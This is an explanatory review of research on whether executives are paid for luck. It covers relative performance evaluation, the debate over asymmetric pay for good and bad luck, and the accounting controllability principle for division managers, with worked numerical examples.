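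Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, show that shareholders may do best to reward an executive when rivals do well. They predict that pay will put more weight on rivals' performance, relative to the company's own, in more competitive industries, and their data on executive pay fit this prediction.

Rajgopal and colleagues found no sign that boards filter out less luck in industries with few large sellers. This does not settle whether Aggarwal and Samwick are right, because their prediction is about more competitive industries and the later study used broad industry categories.

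*Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) tests this more directly by analyzing more than 350,000 American executive pay contracts. Companies that compare themselves with named peers tend to put more weight on beating those that make similar products, whereas a board worried about price wars would put less weight on beating them. Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations*, a summary of research for accountants, likewise reports that companies compete more aggressively when their peer groups overlap more.

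Relative pay also seems to do shareholders little harm at present. Bongioanni and colleagues estimate that current contracts reduce corporate profits by about 0.1% a year and benefit consumers by about 0.1%, compared with a world without relative pay. These effects would be larger if more of executives' pay depended on beating close rivals.

Fear of price wars also explains pay for only one kind of luck, the industry average. A board can subtract the effect of the price of crude or the value of the dollar without comparing the company to its competitors, so doing this gives the executive no reason to harm them. If fear of price wars were the only reason boards didn't filter out luck, they would remove the effects of oil prices and the dollar and leave in the industry average. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that executives were paid for all three.

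### Executives may need to foresee luck, or may not mind it

An oil executive cannot change the price of crude, but he can anticipate changes, so a board that rewards him when the price rises gives him a reason to study the market and prepare. Bertrand and Mullainathan raise this possibility themselves. Holmström similarly argues that an oil executive will invest badly if his pay does not depend on the price.

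Paying for luck is an imprecise way to reward foresight, because it also pays executives who did not prepare. Suppose a rise in oil prices adds 30 to the profit of a typical producer and 45 to the profit of one that leased drilling rigs early. The foresight is worth 15, and a board can reward it by subtracting the typical gain of 30 and paying for the rest. The estimates for oil measure pay for the gain that the price would bring to an average company, which takes no special foresight. A board may still subtract too much, since it may not know how much a typical company would have gained.

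Another argument is that executives can remove the luck themselves. Suppose that an executive's pay moves with the stock market as if he owned $2 million of a market fund. If he also has savings in such a fund, he can sell $2 million of it. His total exposure to the market is then the same as if the board had filtered the market out of his pay. The economists Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn proposed this in 2003. They predicted that boards would filter more for younger and poorer executives, who have less to sell, and found some evidence of this among younger ones.

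When Rajgopal and colleagues repeated the comparison, they found less filtering for executives with more wealth in their company, as the theory predicts, but more filtering for older executives, which contradicts the theory. Their own evidence about outside offers also weakened when they accounted for wealth. The link between luck and past profitability disappeared or changed sign, and the link with press coverage held for the industry's performance but not for the stock market's.

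Even if hedging works perfectly, it only makes a contract that pays for luck as good as one that filters it out. That explains why a board might not bother to filter, but it doesn't give the board a reason to pay for luck. Hedging also carries a risk for shareholders, because an executive who can trade away his exposure to the market might also trade away his exposure to his own company, and with it the incentive they are paying for.

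### The best contract may pay more for success in good times

*A simple explanation of the relative performance evaluation puzzle* (Celentani and Loveira, 2006) drops the assumption that effort and luck add up. In its model, a company either succeeds or fails, and effort makes success more likely by an amount that depends on conditions the executive does not control.

They apply this to oil, where the board can see the price of crude. An executive's effort leads to new discoveries whatever the price, but a discovery is more likely to produce high returns when the price is high. Success at a high price can then be better evidence of effort than success at a low price. The table gives the numbers from their example, with pay in arbitrary units.

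| Price of crude | Result | Probability without effort | Probability with effort | Best pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Success | 15% | 20% | 1.59 |
| Low | Failure | 85% | 80% | 1.20 |
| High | Success | 20% | 40% | 1.90 |
| High | Failure | 80% | 60% | 0.87 |

When the price is high, effort doubles the chance of success, from 20% to 40%. When it is low, effort raises the chance by only a third, from 15% to 20%. The best contract therefore pays 1.90 for success at a high price and 1.59 at a low one. Failure at a high price is also stronger evidence of slacking, so it earns the least. With the preferences that Celentani and Loveira assume in this example, their figures follow the rule

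pay = 1.28 + 1.24·(1 − P₀/P₁)

where P₀ is the probability of the result without effort and P₁ is its probability with effort. In general, pay for success should be higher in good times if effort raises the chance of success by a larger percentage then than in bad times.

This is an application of the informativeness principle, but here subtracting the price is not the best way to use that information. Celentani and Loveira argue that paying executives for observable luck can therefore be the cheapest way to motivate them and need not be a failure of governance. They get similar results when the board is trying to attract talented executives rather than motivate lazy ones.

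The example shows that a good contract can reward success more generously in good times, but it does not by itself explain why researchers found that the typical oil executive earns more when oil is expensive. An executive who works hard earns 0.4 × 1.90 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 1.28 on average when the price is high, and 0.2 × 1.59 + 0.8 × 1.20 = 1.28 when it is low. Average pay is the same, so a researcher who tested whether pay rises with the price of crude would find no pay for luck. With other attitudes to risk, average pay could rise or fall with the price.

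Another explanation is that boards want more effort when conditions are good and have to pay more to get it. Celentani and Loveira attribute this idea to the economists Charles Himmelberg and Glenn Hubbard. When Davis and Hausman tested it in the oil industry, it left about two-thirds of the pay-for-luck effect unexplained.

### How many companies now tie pay to relative returns

Boards have much more explicit ways to filter out luck than they did in the 1980s. The most common is relative total shareholder return, which compares the rise in a company's share price, plus its dividends, with the same figure for other companies. Boards mostly use it in performance shares, where the number of shares an executive receives depends on results.

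Bongioanni and colleagues found that the number of listed American companies with some form of relative performance evaluation in their contracts rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017. It is now normal among the largest companies. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) reports that 58% of performance share awards to chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, use relative shareholder return. A 2023 survey by the Center On Executive Compensation found that 69% of large companies used both absolute and relative measures, up from 56% in 2020. The *2025 Top 250 Report* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), a survey by the consultancy FW Cook, found that the use of relative measures is still rising among the 250 largest companies.

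These figures count companies or awards that use any relative measure, but they don't measure how much pay depends on it. Between 2006 and 2021, only about 10% of the performance goals in the contracts that Bongioanni and colleagues studied were relative. The other 90% were absolute, such as a target for earnings per share, and a company can reach such a target because its whole industry had a good year.

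### Why luck remains in relative contracts

The choice of comparison matters as much as its weight. In 2021, about 40% of the companies with relative contracts compared themselves only with a stock market index, such as the S&P 500. Suppose the market returns 10% in a year when oil prices rise sharply, oil companies return 30% on average, and one of them returns 35%. That company beats the market by 25 points, but 20 of those points come from being in the oil industry. A comparison with other oil companies would credit its executive with 5 points. Colucci warns that even relative returns can depend heavily on market forces, interest rates and the cycles of particular sectors.

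Paying executives in shares can reward luck even when the number of shares depends only on performance relative to peers, because the value of each share still rises with the industry. Suppose an executive will receive 100,000 shares if his company matches its peers, and the shares start at $50 each, making the award worth $5 million. If the whole industry booms and the share price rises to $80, he still receives 100,000 shares for matching the peers, but they are now worth $8 million. To remove the effect of luck completely, the board would have to pay a fixed sum for each level of relative performance, or adjust the award for the rise in the peers' share prices.

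Some boards use relative shareholder return only to adjust a payout based on other measures. IBM's 2026 proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before they vote, describes such a change. The company kept its operational measures and added a modifier that raises or lowers the payout depending on how its shareholder return compares with that of a peer group. The effect depends on the size of the modifier. If a boom lifts the payout from operational measures to 150% of target and the modifier can remove at most a fifth of it, the executive will still receive at least 120% of target.

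Bongioanni and colleagues conclude that many companies formally tie executives' pay to performance relative to competitors, but that this has little effect on what they earn. This helps to explain why executives' pay still moves with the market and has little connection to how competitors perform.

Pressure on boards to use performance awards may now be easing. According to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, the share of companies that use performance-based equity rose from 76% in 2012 to 95% in 2024. One reason was that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, took a negative view of companies that gave less than half of their awards in this form. ISS dropped that requirement for 2026. According to *What 2025 ISS Say on Pay Opposition May Signal*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, ISS may now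 count it in a company's favour if executives receive shares simply for staying long enough. The value of such shares follows the share price in full, so a shift towards them would make pay depend more on luck. Many investors still expect performance awards to be a large part of pay, and it is too early to tell how many boards will change their plans.

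## Whether executives gain from good luck but do not lose from bad

Executives' pay may rise more with good luck than it falls with equally bad luck, a pattern economists call asymmetric pay for luck. An early sign of it came from the oil industry, where Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, compared yearly changes in oil CEOs' average pay with yearly changes in the price of crude. The two moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years. In the other five, the price fell and pay rose.

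This count is weak evidence, because executives' pay was also rising for other reasons. Suppose that pay grows by 5% a year whatever happens to oil, and also rises or falls by 0.2% for every 1% rise or fall in the oil price. Pay then rises 7% in a year when the price rises 10%, and 3% in a year when the price falls 10%, even though the board has treated good and bad luck alike. A proper test has to compare how strongly pay responds to price rises with how strongly it responds to price falls.

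### Why executives would want only the good luck

Garvey and Milbourn (2006), in *Asymmetric benchmarking in compensation*, made the first detailed test. They argued, against the skimming view, that ordinary pay for luck is a poor way for executives to enrich themselves because it also lowers their pay when luck is bad.

Suppose a board makes an executive's pay rise and fall as if she had borrowed $2 million and put it in a stock market fund. If the market returns 8% and the loan costs 3%, she gains $100,000. If the market falls by 20%, she loses $460,000. Shares usually return more than loans cost, so she will gain on average, but only as a reward for bearing the risk. She could have made the same bet herself by borrowing the money and buying the fund, so the arrangement is worth almost nothing to her when the board grants it.

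Pay that depends on the market is worth a lot to an executive in advance if she can avoid the losses. An executive with influence over her board would want it to ignore the market after a good year, but to take into account that other companies' shares also fell after a bad one. Her pay would then rise with the market and fall little when the market fell. Garvey and Milbourn therefore looked for benchmarking that boards apply after the event, and only when the benchmark has fallen.

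### How the test works

The original test used data from 1992 to 2001. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) later repeated it and describe the method in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*. The researcher first predicts each company's yearly share return from the returns of other companies in its industry. The predicted part counts as luck and the rest as skill. The researcher then multiplies both by the company's market value at the start of the year to convert them into dollars.

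The second step relates the change in the chief executive's pay to luck:

change in pay = γ₁·L + γ₂·L·R + γ₃·L·B + other terms

Here L is luck in dollars. R ranks companies from 0 to 1 by how variable their luck is, and is included because boards tend to tie pay less closely to results at riskier companies. B is 1 if luck was bad and 0 if it was good. The other terms include skill and the executive's time in office. At a company in the middle of the ranking, where R is 0.5, each dollar of good luck changes pay by γ₁ + 0.5γ₂, and each dollar of bad luck changes it by γ₁ + 0.5γ₂ + γ₃. If γ₃ is negative, a dollar of bad luck lowers pay by less than a dollar of good luck raises it.

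Garvey and Milbourn found that executives' pay rose by 79 cents for every $1,000 that good luck added to their company's value and fell by 60 cents for every $1,000 that bad luck took away. Across their tests, the average executive lost 25% to 45% less from bad luck than she gained from good. At a company worth $1.3 billion, a lucky 20% rise in value would add about $206,000 to her pay, and an unlucky 20% fall would cut it by about $157,000. If the two are equally likely, she gains about $25,000 a year on average. In an early draft of the paper, *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2003), they estimated a larger benefit of about $75,000 for the median executive, or 5% of total pay.

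In *Corporate governance has dark side and bright side*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Milbourn described one way boards let executives gain from good luck without losing from bad. Some granted more stock options when the market fell but did not grant fewer when it rose. He called the result an inappropriate transfer of wealth from shareholders to executives.

Awards of a fixed dollar value can also soften bad luck, even if the board doesn't intend this. A $4 million award buys 80,000 shares at $50 each and 200,000 shares at $20. If the price recovers from $20 to $50, the 200,000 shares are worth $10 million. The award counts as $4 million of pay in either year, so a study that values shares when the board grants them leaves out this gain.

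Asymmetry could also arise without skimming, because a board may have to raise pay in good years to match outside offers, then hesitate to cut it in bad years for fear that the executive will leave. The economists Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen found asymmetry at companies that paid their chief executives less than the median of their peers, where this fear should be greatest. If executives were taking advantage of weak boards, asymmetry should be strongest among those whose pay is already high.

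### Later evidence of asymmetry

Davis and Hausman also estimated separate effects for rising and falling years in their study of oil and gas producers. The table shows the change in executives' pay associated with a 1% difference in each measure.

| Measure | Rising years | Falling years | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's market value, whatever the cause | 0.28% | 0.21% | 0.4% |
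| Price of crude | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Market value as predicted from the price of crude | 0.29% | 0.18% | 6.7% |

The second row shows by far the largest gap, with an effect more than three times as strong in years when the price rose as in years when it fell. Unlike Bizjak and colleagues, Davis and Hausman found asymmetry both among executives paid above the median of their peers and among those paid below it. The fear of losing underpaid executives therefore doesn't explain all of the asymmetry.

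The 2014 crash gives a rough check on these numbers. Between January 2014 and January 2016, the price of crude fell from nearly $100 to just over $30, and the chief executives of 30 large producers lost an average of a little over $500,000 in annual pay. Chief executives in the sample had been earning about $8 million a year, so they lost roughly 6%. A price drop of that size would have cut their pay by about 7% at the rate for falling years and by about a fifth at the rate for rising years.

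However, the gap may partly reflect timing. The regression uses the December price, which in several years differed from the year's average by at least 25%. If the price collapses in the autumn, a board that granted shares in the spring will seem to have ignored a collapse that had not happened yet. The estimate also rests on only 24 yearly price changes, only some of which were falls.

Davis and Hausman cite a pay consultant who looked at 32 large producers after the price crash at the end of 2015 and found that half had used their discretion to cut annual bonuses below the formula amount. This counts against the idea that boards use discretion only to protect executives. But bonus formulas often reward production, which can stay high while the price collapses, so a company could cut its bonuses and still pay more than its results for shareholders justified.

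Executives' pay at Chinese listed companies between 2000 and 2010 was asymmetric in a different sense. It followed profits more closely when the company made money than when it lost money, and more closely when the company did better than the median of its industry or region. The first comparison mixes luck with skill, and the second mainly concerns skill because it measures a company against others in the same conditions, so neither directly tests pay for luck. The asymmetry had little to do with who owned the company or how it was governed, which is hard to reconcile with skimming.

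Danis (2015), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation (Digest Summary)*, describes a study of 10,475 observations up to 2008, each covering one chief executive in one year. The study split each company's return on assets into a part it shared with its industry and a part of its own. In good years for the industry, executives gained from the luck but received nothing extra for beating their rivals. In bad years, they gained from beating their rivals. They received only the larger of the two rewards and were protected from the worst outcomes.

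This is the selective benchmarking that Garvey and Milbourn predicted, but the pattern was stronger at companies with strong governance. The study concluded that the asymmetry is not a sign of executives taking money from shareholders, because strong boards should have resisted that more than weak ones.

### More than 200 versions of one test

Daniel and colleagues doubted that the asymmetry exists. They pointed out that a researcher running the two-step test must make at least 17 decisions, each with several reasonable answers. These include how to separate luck from skill, whether to measure pay in dollars or in proportion to last year's, and how bad a year must be to count as bad luck. Their list of options allows almost 3.5 million combinations.

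Their preferred version uses 24,714 observations of American companies from 1992 to 2014. It estimates how closely each company's monthly returns followed its industry and the market under each chief executive, and measures luck as a percentage return. One percentage point of good luck raised pay by $13,056, and one point of bad luck lowered it by $16,472. The difference is in the opposite direction from the one Garvey and Milbourn found, and it is not statistically significant.

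They then changed one decision at a time, which gave 28 more versions. To check that their starting point had not determined the result, they repeated the exercise from five other starting points. This produced 129 different versions, and fewer than 3% showed significant asymmetry in executives' favour. Adding separate tests for groups of companies, periods and industries brought the total to 205 versions, and the share fell below 2%. Asymmetry did not appear at companies with either weak or strong governance. In several versions, executives lost significantly more from bad luck than they gained from good luck.

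Even if there were no asymmetry, a test at the significance level used would find one in executives' favour about 5% of the time, so these shares are no higher than chance would produce. The 205 versions are not independent, because they all use the same companies and years, but they do show that most reasonable ways of testing for the asymmetry do not find it.

The individual estimates are also imprecise. In the preferred version, executives lose $3,416 more per percentage point of bad luck than they gain per percentage point of good luck, with a standard error of about $4,900. The true difference could be about $6,000 in the other direction, which would mean that executives lose less from bad luck than they gain from good luck, by almost half the estimated gain.

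A point of bad luck would then reduce pay by about $7,000, while a point of good luck raises it by $13,056. That asymmetry would be as large as the one Garvey and Milbourn reported, so this version alone cannot rule theirs out. Daniel and colleagues argue that low precision cannot explain their result, because the estimate has the wrong sign for asymmetry. The sign of one imprecise estimate is not enough to show that, and the stronger argument is that so few of the other versions produced negative estimates.

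### Repeating the original test

Daniel and colleagues also followed Garvey and Milbourn's method as closely as they could, and at first found a similar asymmetry. In data for 1992 to 2014, pay rose by 40 cents for every $1,000 of good luck and fell by 36 cents for every $1,000 of bad luck. This 10% gap is smaller than the original 25% but statistically significant. The table shows the results of slight changes to the method.

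| Version of Garvey and Milbourn's test | Gain per $1,000 of good luck | Loss per $1,000 of bad luck | Significant asymmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As close to the original as possible | 40 cents | 36 cents | Yes |
| Without the largest 1% of companies each year | 44 cents | 36 cents | No |
| Without the largest 2% | 42 cents | 30 cents | No |
| Without the largest 5% | 42 cents | 47 cents | No |
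| Extreme values of luck and skill capped | 10 cents | 10 cents | No |
| Industry average counts all companies equally | 35 cents | 31 cents | Yes |
| Industry average weights companies by value | 34 cents | 33 cents | No |

### Measuring luck in dollars or percentages

The first choice that matters is whether to measure luck in dollars, because doing so can make pay look asymmetric when it isn't. Suppose a small company is worth $1 billion and pays its chief executive $1 million, while a giant is worth $200 billion and pays $20 million. Each board changes pay by 0.5% for every percentage point of luck, good or bad. If the small company has 10% good luck, it gains $100 million and its executive gains $50,000, or 50 cents per $1,000. If the giant has 10% bad luck, it loses $20 billion and its executive loses $1 million, or 5 cents per $1,000.

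A researcher who puts these two companies in one regression measured in dollars will conclude that executives gain ten times as much from good luck as they lose from bad, although neither board treats good and bad luck differently. If the larger company had been the lucky one, the same regression would show executives losing more from bad luck than they gain from good. The result depends on which years happened to be good for the largest companies, because their dollar amounts dominate the estimate.

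Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Luck and skill should be unrelated, and they are when measured in percentages. When measured in dollars, they have a correlation of −0.5, and among the largest fifth of companies almost all of that correlation comes from the top 2% by size. When Daniel and colleagues measured luck in percentages but kept the rest of Garvey and Milbourn's method, the asymmetry disappeared.

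Measuring luck in percentages can also mislead if pay is still measured in dollars. In the example, a point of luck is worth $5,000 to the small company's executive and $100,000 to the large company's, so the same two companies would make bad luck look 20 times as costly. The fairest comparison measures both luck and pay in percentages. When Daniel and colleagues did this, one point of good luck raised pay by about 0.29% and one point of bad luck lowered it by about 0.37%, a difference that was not significant.

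Measuring in dollars does not produce the asymmetry by itself. When Daniel and colleagues switched their preferred version to dollars, they still found almost no gap between good luck (52 cents) and bad (51 cents). The original result depended on combining dollars with other choices, such as leaving extreme values in and using a single regression for all companies.

They conclude that the largest companies caused the asymmetry, and that the other 99% show none. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The estimated gap widens from 4 cents to 8 without the largest 1% of companies, and to 12 without the largest 2%. It loses statistical significance only because the estimate becomes less precise. The gap reverses once they leave out the largest 5%.

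### Averaging an industry

The second choice is how to calculate the industry's return, which determines whether a company had good or bad luck. Suppose one of an industry's ten companies accounts for 90% of its total value. In one year that company's shares fall 20% and the other nine companies' shares rise 10%. If every company counts equally, the industry returned 7%, so its companies had good luck. If companies count in proportion to their value, the industry returned −17%, so they had bad luck.

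Garvey and Milbourn used both averages at once. Daniel and colleagues found this puzzling, because the two have a correlation of 82% and measure much the same thing. The asymmetry remained with only the equal-weighted average, but with only the value-weighted average it shrank to about 1 cent and was no longer significant. The equal-weighted average is less sensitive to how well the largest firms' own managers did, while the value-weighted one is closer to what happened to the industry's shareholders as a whole.

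Daniel and colleagues made nine such small changes to the original test, not counting one that left out large companies, and seven removed the asymmetry.

### Whether the asymmetry ended after 2001

The asymmetry also failed to replicate on new data. It was present in Garvey and Milbourn's own period, 1992 to 2001, but from 2002 to 2014 pay rose by 41 cents for every $1,000 of good luck and fell by 42 cents for every $1,000 of bad luck. Daniel and colleagues found no asymmetry in six of the nine overlapping five-year windows in the later period.

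Boards may have changed their behaviour after the accounting scandals and new pay rules of the early 2000s. *The relative CEO to employee pay for luck*, which covers 1949 to 2020, found that regulations from that decade reduced the asymmetry in chief executives' pay for luck relative to that of median employees. However, the preferred version of Daniel and colleagues' test shows no asymmetry either before or after 2006.

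The debate has continued since the 2020 paper. The long study to 2020 found asymmetry for both chief executives and median employees, although it was stronger for chief executives. Ordinary employees have no control over the board, so part of the pattern may come from employers' reluctance to cut anyone's pay. Ning, Hu and Xu (2024), in *CEO pay-performance sensitivity and pay for luck and asymmetry*, also study asymmetry and how changes in regulation affected it.

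### Oil companies and the average company

Davis and Hausman's finding for oil is compatible with no asymmetry on average across all industries. Their 78 producers made up about 2% of the 3,664 companies in the database they used. If oil executives lose 70% less from bad luck than they gain from good, as the estimates for the price of crude suggest, and all other executives are treated symmetrically, the average executive would lose only about 1.5% less, which no study of this kind could detect. Daniel and colleagues tested seven broad groups of industries separately and found no significant asymmetry in any, but oil and gas producers would be only part of one group.

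Davis and Hausman did not test their asymmetry result in anything like the 205 versions, and their main estimate of pay for luck was sensitive to how they allowed for trends in pay. Using the price of crude to measure luck avoids some of the choices that undid Garvey and Milbourn's result, but the oil evidence needs a similar check before it can be treated as strong.

### What symmetry means

If Daniel and colleagues are right, boards still reward chief executives for good luck and penalize them for bad luck. In their preferred estimates, 20 points of good luck raise a chief executive's pay by about $260,000, and 20 points of bad luck lower it by about $330,000. Under the simple theory of pay, both figures should be zero.

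Even if pay responds equally to good and bad luck, the gains and losses need not cancel out over time, because share prices usually rise. The measure of luck was positive in more than three-quarters of the company-years in Daniel and colleagues' data, so executives gained from luck in most years. Executives can also lose their jobs because of bad luck, but the test doesn't capture this because Daniel and colleagues left out the years in which chief executives departed.

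The case that pay for luck is a form of skimming is weaker if pay falls with bad luck as much as it rises with good luck. By Garvey and Milbourn's own argument, an executive who bears the losses as well as the gains receives little that she could not buy in the market, so she has little reason to use her influence to get it. Daniel and colleagues note that executives may still be taking too much in other ways, and that their result rules out only asymmetric pay for luck.

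## Division managers and the controllability principle

Most managers answer to a more senior manager rather than a board, and that manager judges them partly by the results of the division, factory or department they run. Luck affects these results too, and accountants deal with it through the controllability principle, which holds that managers should answer only for what they can control. This is similar to the economists' advice to filter out visible luck, but the two sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

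### Where the rule comes from

*The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers' Responses* (Fischer, 2010) traces the controllability principle to nineteenth-century American railroads, whose head offices had to direct managers working far away. In 1885 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, thought it obvious that a company could hold a manager responsible for results only if it gave him "pretty full power over the property" he needed to produce them.

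As other companies split into divisions, senior managers could no longer watch what each division's manager did, so they judged results instead. For this purpose, accountants developed responsibility accounting, which assigns each manager certain costs, revenues or profits and measures her against them. The term appears in the title of a 1950 article listed in a bibliography by the accounting professor James Martin. In a 1965 book on divisional companies, David Solomons recommended that head offices ignore matters outside a division's control when they appraise its management. Most textbooks on the subject now include this rule, called the controllability principle.

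A company can follow the controllability principle by choosing its measures in advance, for example by omitting the rent on a building that head office leased from a factory manager's report. It can also adjust the results afterwards, such as by adding back the loss from a flood. Adjusting is a form of filtering, while omitting a measure also discards any information it contains.

### Fairness and motivation

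Supporters of the controllability principle argue that it is fair, because people resent losing a bonus over something they did not do. They also argue that it motivates people, who work harder when they expect their work to change the result. A manager whose results depend mostly on the exchange rate may decide that effort is pointless. Fischer also cites research on learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after repeated experience of having no influence.

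*What is this thing called controllability?* (Chua, Graaf and Kraus, 2026) reviews research on other harms. A manager who expects to be blamed for bad luck may protect herself by asking for a looser budget than she needs. An "excuse culture" may also develop, in which managers attribute every poor result to outside events.

In the economic case for filtering out luck, luck is harmful because it adds risk, but it does not weaken the incentive. The argument from motivation therefore rests on psychology, particularly on managers losing sight of the link between their work and their results. The controllability principle itself also gives managers a reason to make excuses, since a manager who answers only for what she controls gains by persuading her superior that a bad result was outside her control.

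### Antle and Demski's criticism

In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Antle and Demski (1988) proposed that head office should ask whether a measure adds information about the manager's action, given the other measures it already has, rather than whether she controls the measure. This applies the informativeness principle to managers inside a company. Fischer calls definitions of this kind the conditional controllability principle.

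Suppose two divisions of a company sell in the same market, which is good half the time and bad half the time. Head office cannot see whether the market is good or how hard the first division's manager works. In a good market, her division succeeds 90% of the time if she works hard and 60% if she does not. In a bad market, the figures are 40% and 10%. The second division succeeds 80% of the time in a good market and 20% in a bad one, however hard the first manager works.

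| Her division | Other division | Probability if she works hard | Probability if she does not | Best pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 25% | 10% | 159 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 40% | 25% | 135 |
| Fails | Fails | 25% | 40% | 55 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 10% | 25% | 12 |

The other division succeeds half the time whether or not the manager works hard, so its result alone is no evidence of her effort. But it helps head office interpret her own division's result. If both divisions fail, the market was probably bad. If only hers fails, the market was probably good, and the failure is 2.5 times as likely if she slacked as if she worked hard.

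The last column gives her best pay, in thousands of dollars, if she values pay by its square root, hard work costs her 2 units on that scale, and another job would give her 8. If head office could see her work, it would pay her a flat 100, since the square root of 100 covers both. As it cannot, the cheapest contract that makes hard work worth her while is

√pay = 10 + 4.34·(1 − P₀/P₁)

where P₀ is the probability of the two results if she does not work hard and P₁ is the probability if she does.

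A failure costs her much more when the other division succeeds, although she has no influence over that division. This breaks the controllability principle. If her contract used only her own division's result, she would earn 152 for success and 32 for failure, and the company would pay her 110.1 on average. Under the contract in the table, it pays 108.7. Her average satisfaction is the same under both contracts, and the company saves money because she bears less risk under the one in the table.

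The controllability principle can also allow measures that add no information about what a manager did. Suppose a division pays its salespeople a commission of exactly 5% of sales. The manager influences commissions by influencing sales, so head office could reasonably hold her responsible for them. But once head office knows the sales, it can calculate the commissions, so measuring them gives it no further evidence of her actions.

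The example assumes that the two managers cannot affect each other's results, but they often can, by sharing customers or lending each other staff. Pay that falls when the other division succeeds then discourages help, as Holmström warned. However, when a manager can help, the other division's success is also evidence that she did, so the best contract may reward her for it. Under Antle and Demski's test, the other division's result should count even when she cannot help. Whether it should raise or lower her pay depends on how much of it comes from the shared market and how much from her help.

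Schwartz, Spires and Young (2017) point out in *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* that a measure can be informative about an employee's actions and still be useless for evaluating her if it concerns an intermediate task, such as preparing parts for assembly. If her pay depends on the finished product, she may already have enough reason to prepare the parts well.

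### How far companies follow the rule

According to Fischer, several studies find that companies rarely apply the principle. Some deliberately include uncontrollable factors because they think it serves the company, and others cannot separate what a manager controlled from what she did not. Machida and Oshika (2021), in *Perception of the Controllability Principle and its Consequences for Budgetary Control*, cite five of the same studies as cases in which companies applied the principle effectively. The two accounts probably disagree because companies adjust for some factors and not for others, so the same company can be an example of applying the principle or of failing to apply it.

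Chua and colleagues report that a 2011 study by Bol and Smith found that superiors used their own judgement to make up for subordinates' bad luck but did not take away credit for good luck. Researchers have looked for the same asymmetry in chief executives' pay. In this case the superior makes the adjustment, so the asymmetry cannot come from the subordinate controlling the process.

Managers do not want their evaluations adjusted for every kind of luck. Giraud, Langevin and Mendoza surveyed 265 French managers about three kinds of uncontrollable factor: events outside the company, the actions of other units, and decisions made higher up. As Machida and Oshika describe the results, managers generally wanted the company to adjust for the actions of colleagues and superiors but not for outside events, partly because they thought adjusting for outside events would be subjective and unfair.

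This is nearly the opposite of what the theory of pay implies. A fall in the whole market is the easiest kind of luck to filter out, because it affects many divisions at once. But managers in the French study saw dealing with some outside risks as part of their job, and thought that some influence over a result was enough to make them responsible for it. They may also distinguish bad luck from a loss that a colleague caused and could have avoided.

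### Stress and initiative

Two studies of one survey illustrate the costs and benefits of breaking the controllability principle. In *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance*, Burkert, Fischer and Schäffer (2011) used the answers of 440 managers to study two kinds of strain, role ambiguity (not knowing what the company expects) and role conflict (facing demands that are hard to reconcile). For example, a manager who is responsible for sales but cannot set prices may not know whether to please her customers or the colleague who sets the prices.

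Managers performed better when their companies applied the principle, and these two kinds of strain accounted for the whole effect. The effect was not significant among top-level managers, who seem to cope better with factors they cannot control, though the survey may have included too few of them to detect an effect.

The second study used answers from 432 of these managers. Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior*, a summary for general readers, reports that less controllable measures created stress but also made managers show more initiative. Managers coped by taking a broader view of their jobs and working with colleagues on problems that none of them could solve alone. In the earlier example, the manager who cannot set prices might persuade the colleague who sets them to offer large customers a discount.

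Both studies use the same data, so neither confirms the other. Together they suggest that the same conflicting demands can harm a manager's own work while making her more useful to the rest of the company. Companies may also give broad measures to managers who already take a broad view of their jobs. The researchers tested this explanation and found no support for it, but a single survey cannot rule it out.

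Machida and Oshika's 2018 survey of 1,000 managers of Japanese companies found a more favourable effect. Managers who saw their measures as less controllable used budgets more, trusted their superiors more and helped colleagues more, and this was associated with better performance. Machida and Oshika note that Japanese companies are reputed to define individual responsibilities less clearly than Western ones, but that there is no clear evidence for this. If they do, Japanese managers may find it more natural to answer for shared results. The managers rated their own performance, however, and people who trust their superiors may also be inclined to rate themselves well.

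Some companies deliberately break the controllability principle. Machida and Oshika cite a long field study by Simons and Dávila (2021), which found that doing so helped companies that were changing their strategy. A manager who is given a new target but too few resources of her own to meet it has to get help from other departments.

### Learning from what one cannot control

Antle and Demski consider what head office can learn from an uncontrollable measure, while Zureich (2023), in *The (un)controllability principle*, looks at what the employee can learn from one. People who concentrate on a goal tend to ignore information that seems unrelated to it. A shop manager whose bonus depends only on her own sales may never look at another branch's figures, even if they would show her which products are about to become popular. If part of her bonus depends on that branch, she has a reason to look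 at its figures.

Zureich tested this in a decision-making experiment. Participants made better decisions when their pay depended partly on factors they could not control, even though this weakened their financial incentive by tying less of their pay to their own choices. The improvement was larger when the uncontrollable factors contained more useful information and when participants were more focused on their goals. The results fit the explanation that participants learned more because they were more attentive.

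Filtering would remove this benefit along with the risk. The experiment does not show that the benefit outweighs the extra risk in a real job, where more money is at stake over many years. The benefit also matters less for managers who already study their competitors and sister divisions. A company could instead circulate the figures without tying pay to them, but if Zureich is right about attention, its most goal-focused managers would be the least likely to read them.

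### When superior and subordinate disagree

The controllability principle assumes that superiors and subordinates can agree on what the subordinate controls. *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments* (Gay, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which both judged the same result, with the subordinate's actual degree of control held constant. Subordinates consistently thought they had less control over bad results than their superiors did, and sometimes thought they had more control over good ones.

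Suppose a division misses its profit target by $1 million. Its manager blames $800,000 of the shortfall on a supplier's bankruptcy, but her superior thinks only $400,000 was unavoidable. If he adds $400,000 back to the division's profit, he believes he has applied the principle fairly, while she believes he has blamed her for $400,000 of bad luck. When judgements differed in this way, subordinates saw less fairness, trusted their superiors less and were less satisfied with their jobs. They also said they would work less hard and were more likely to leave.

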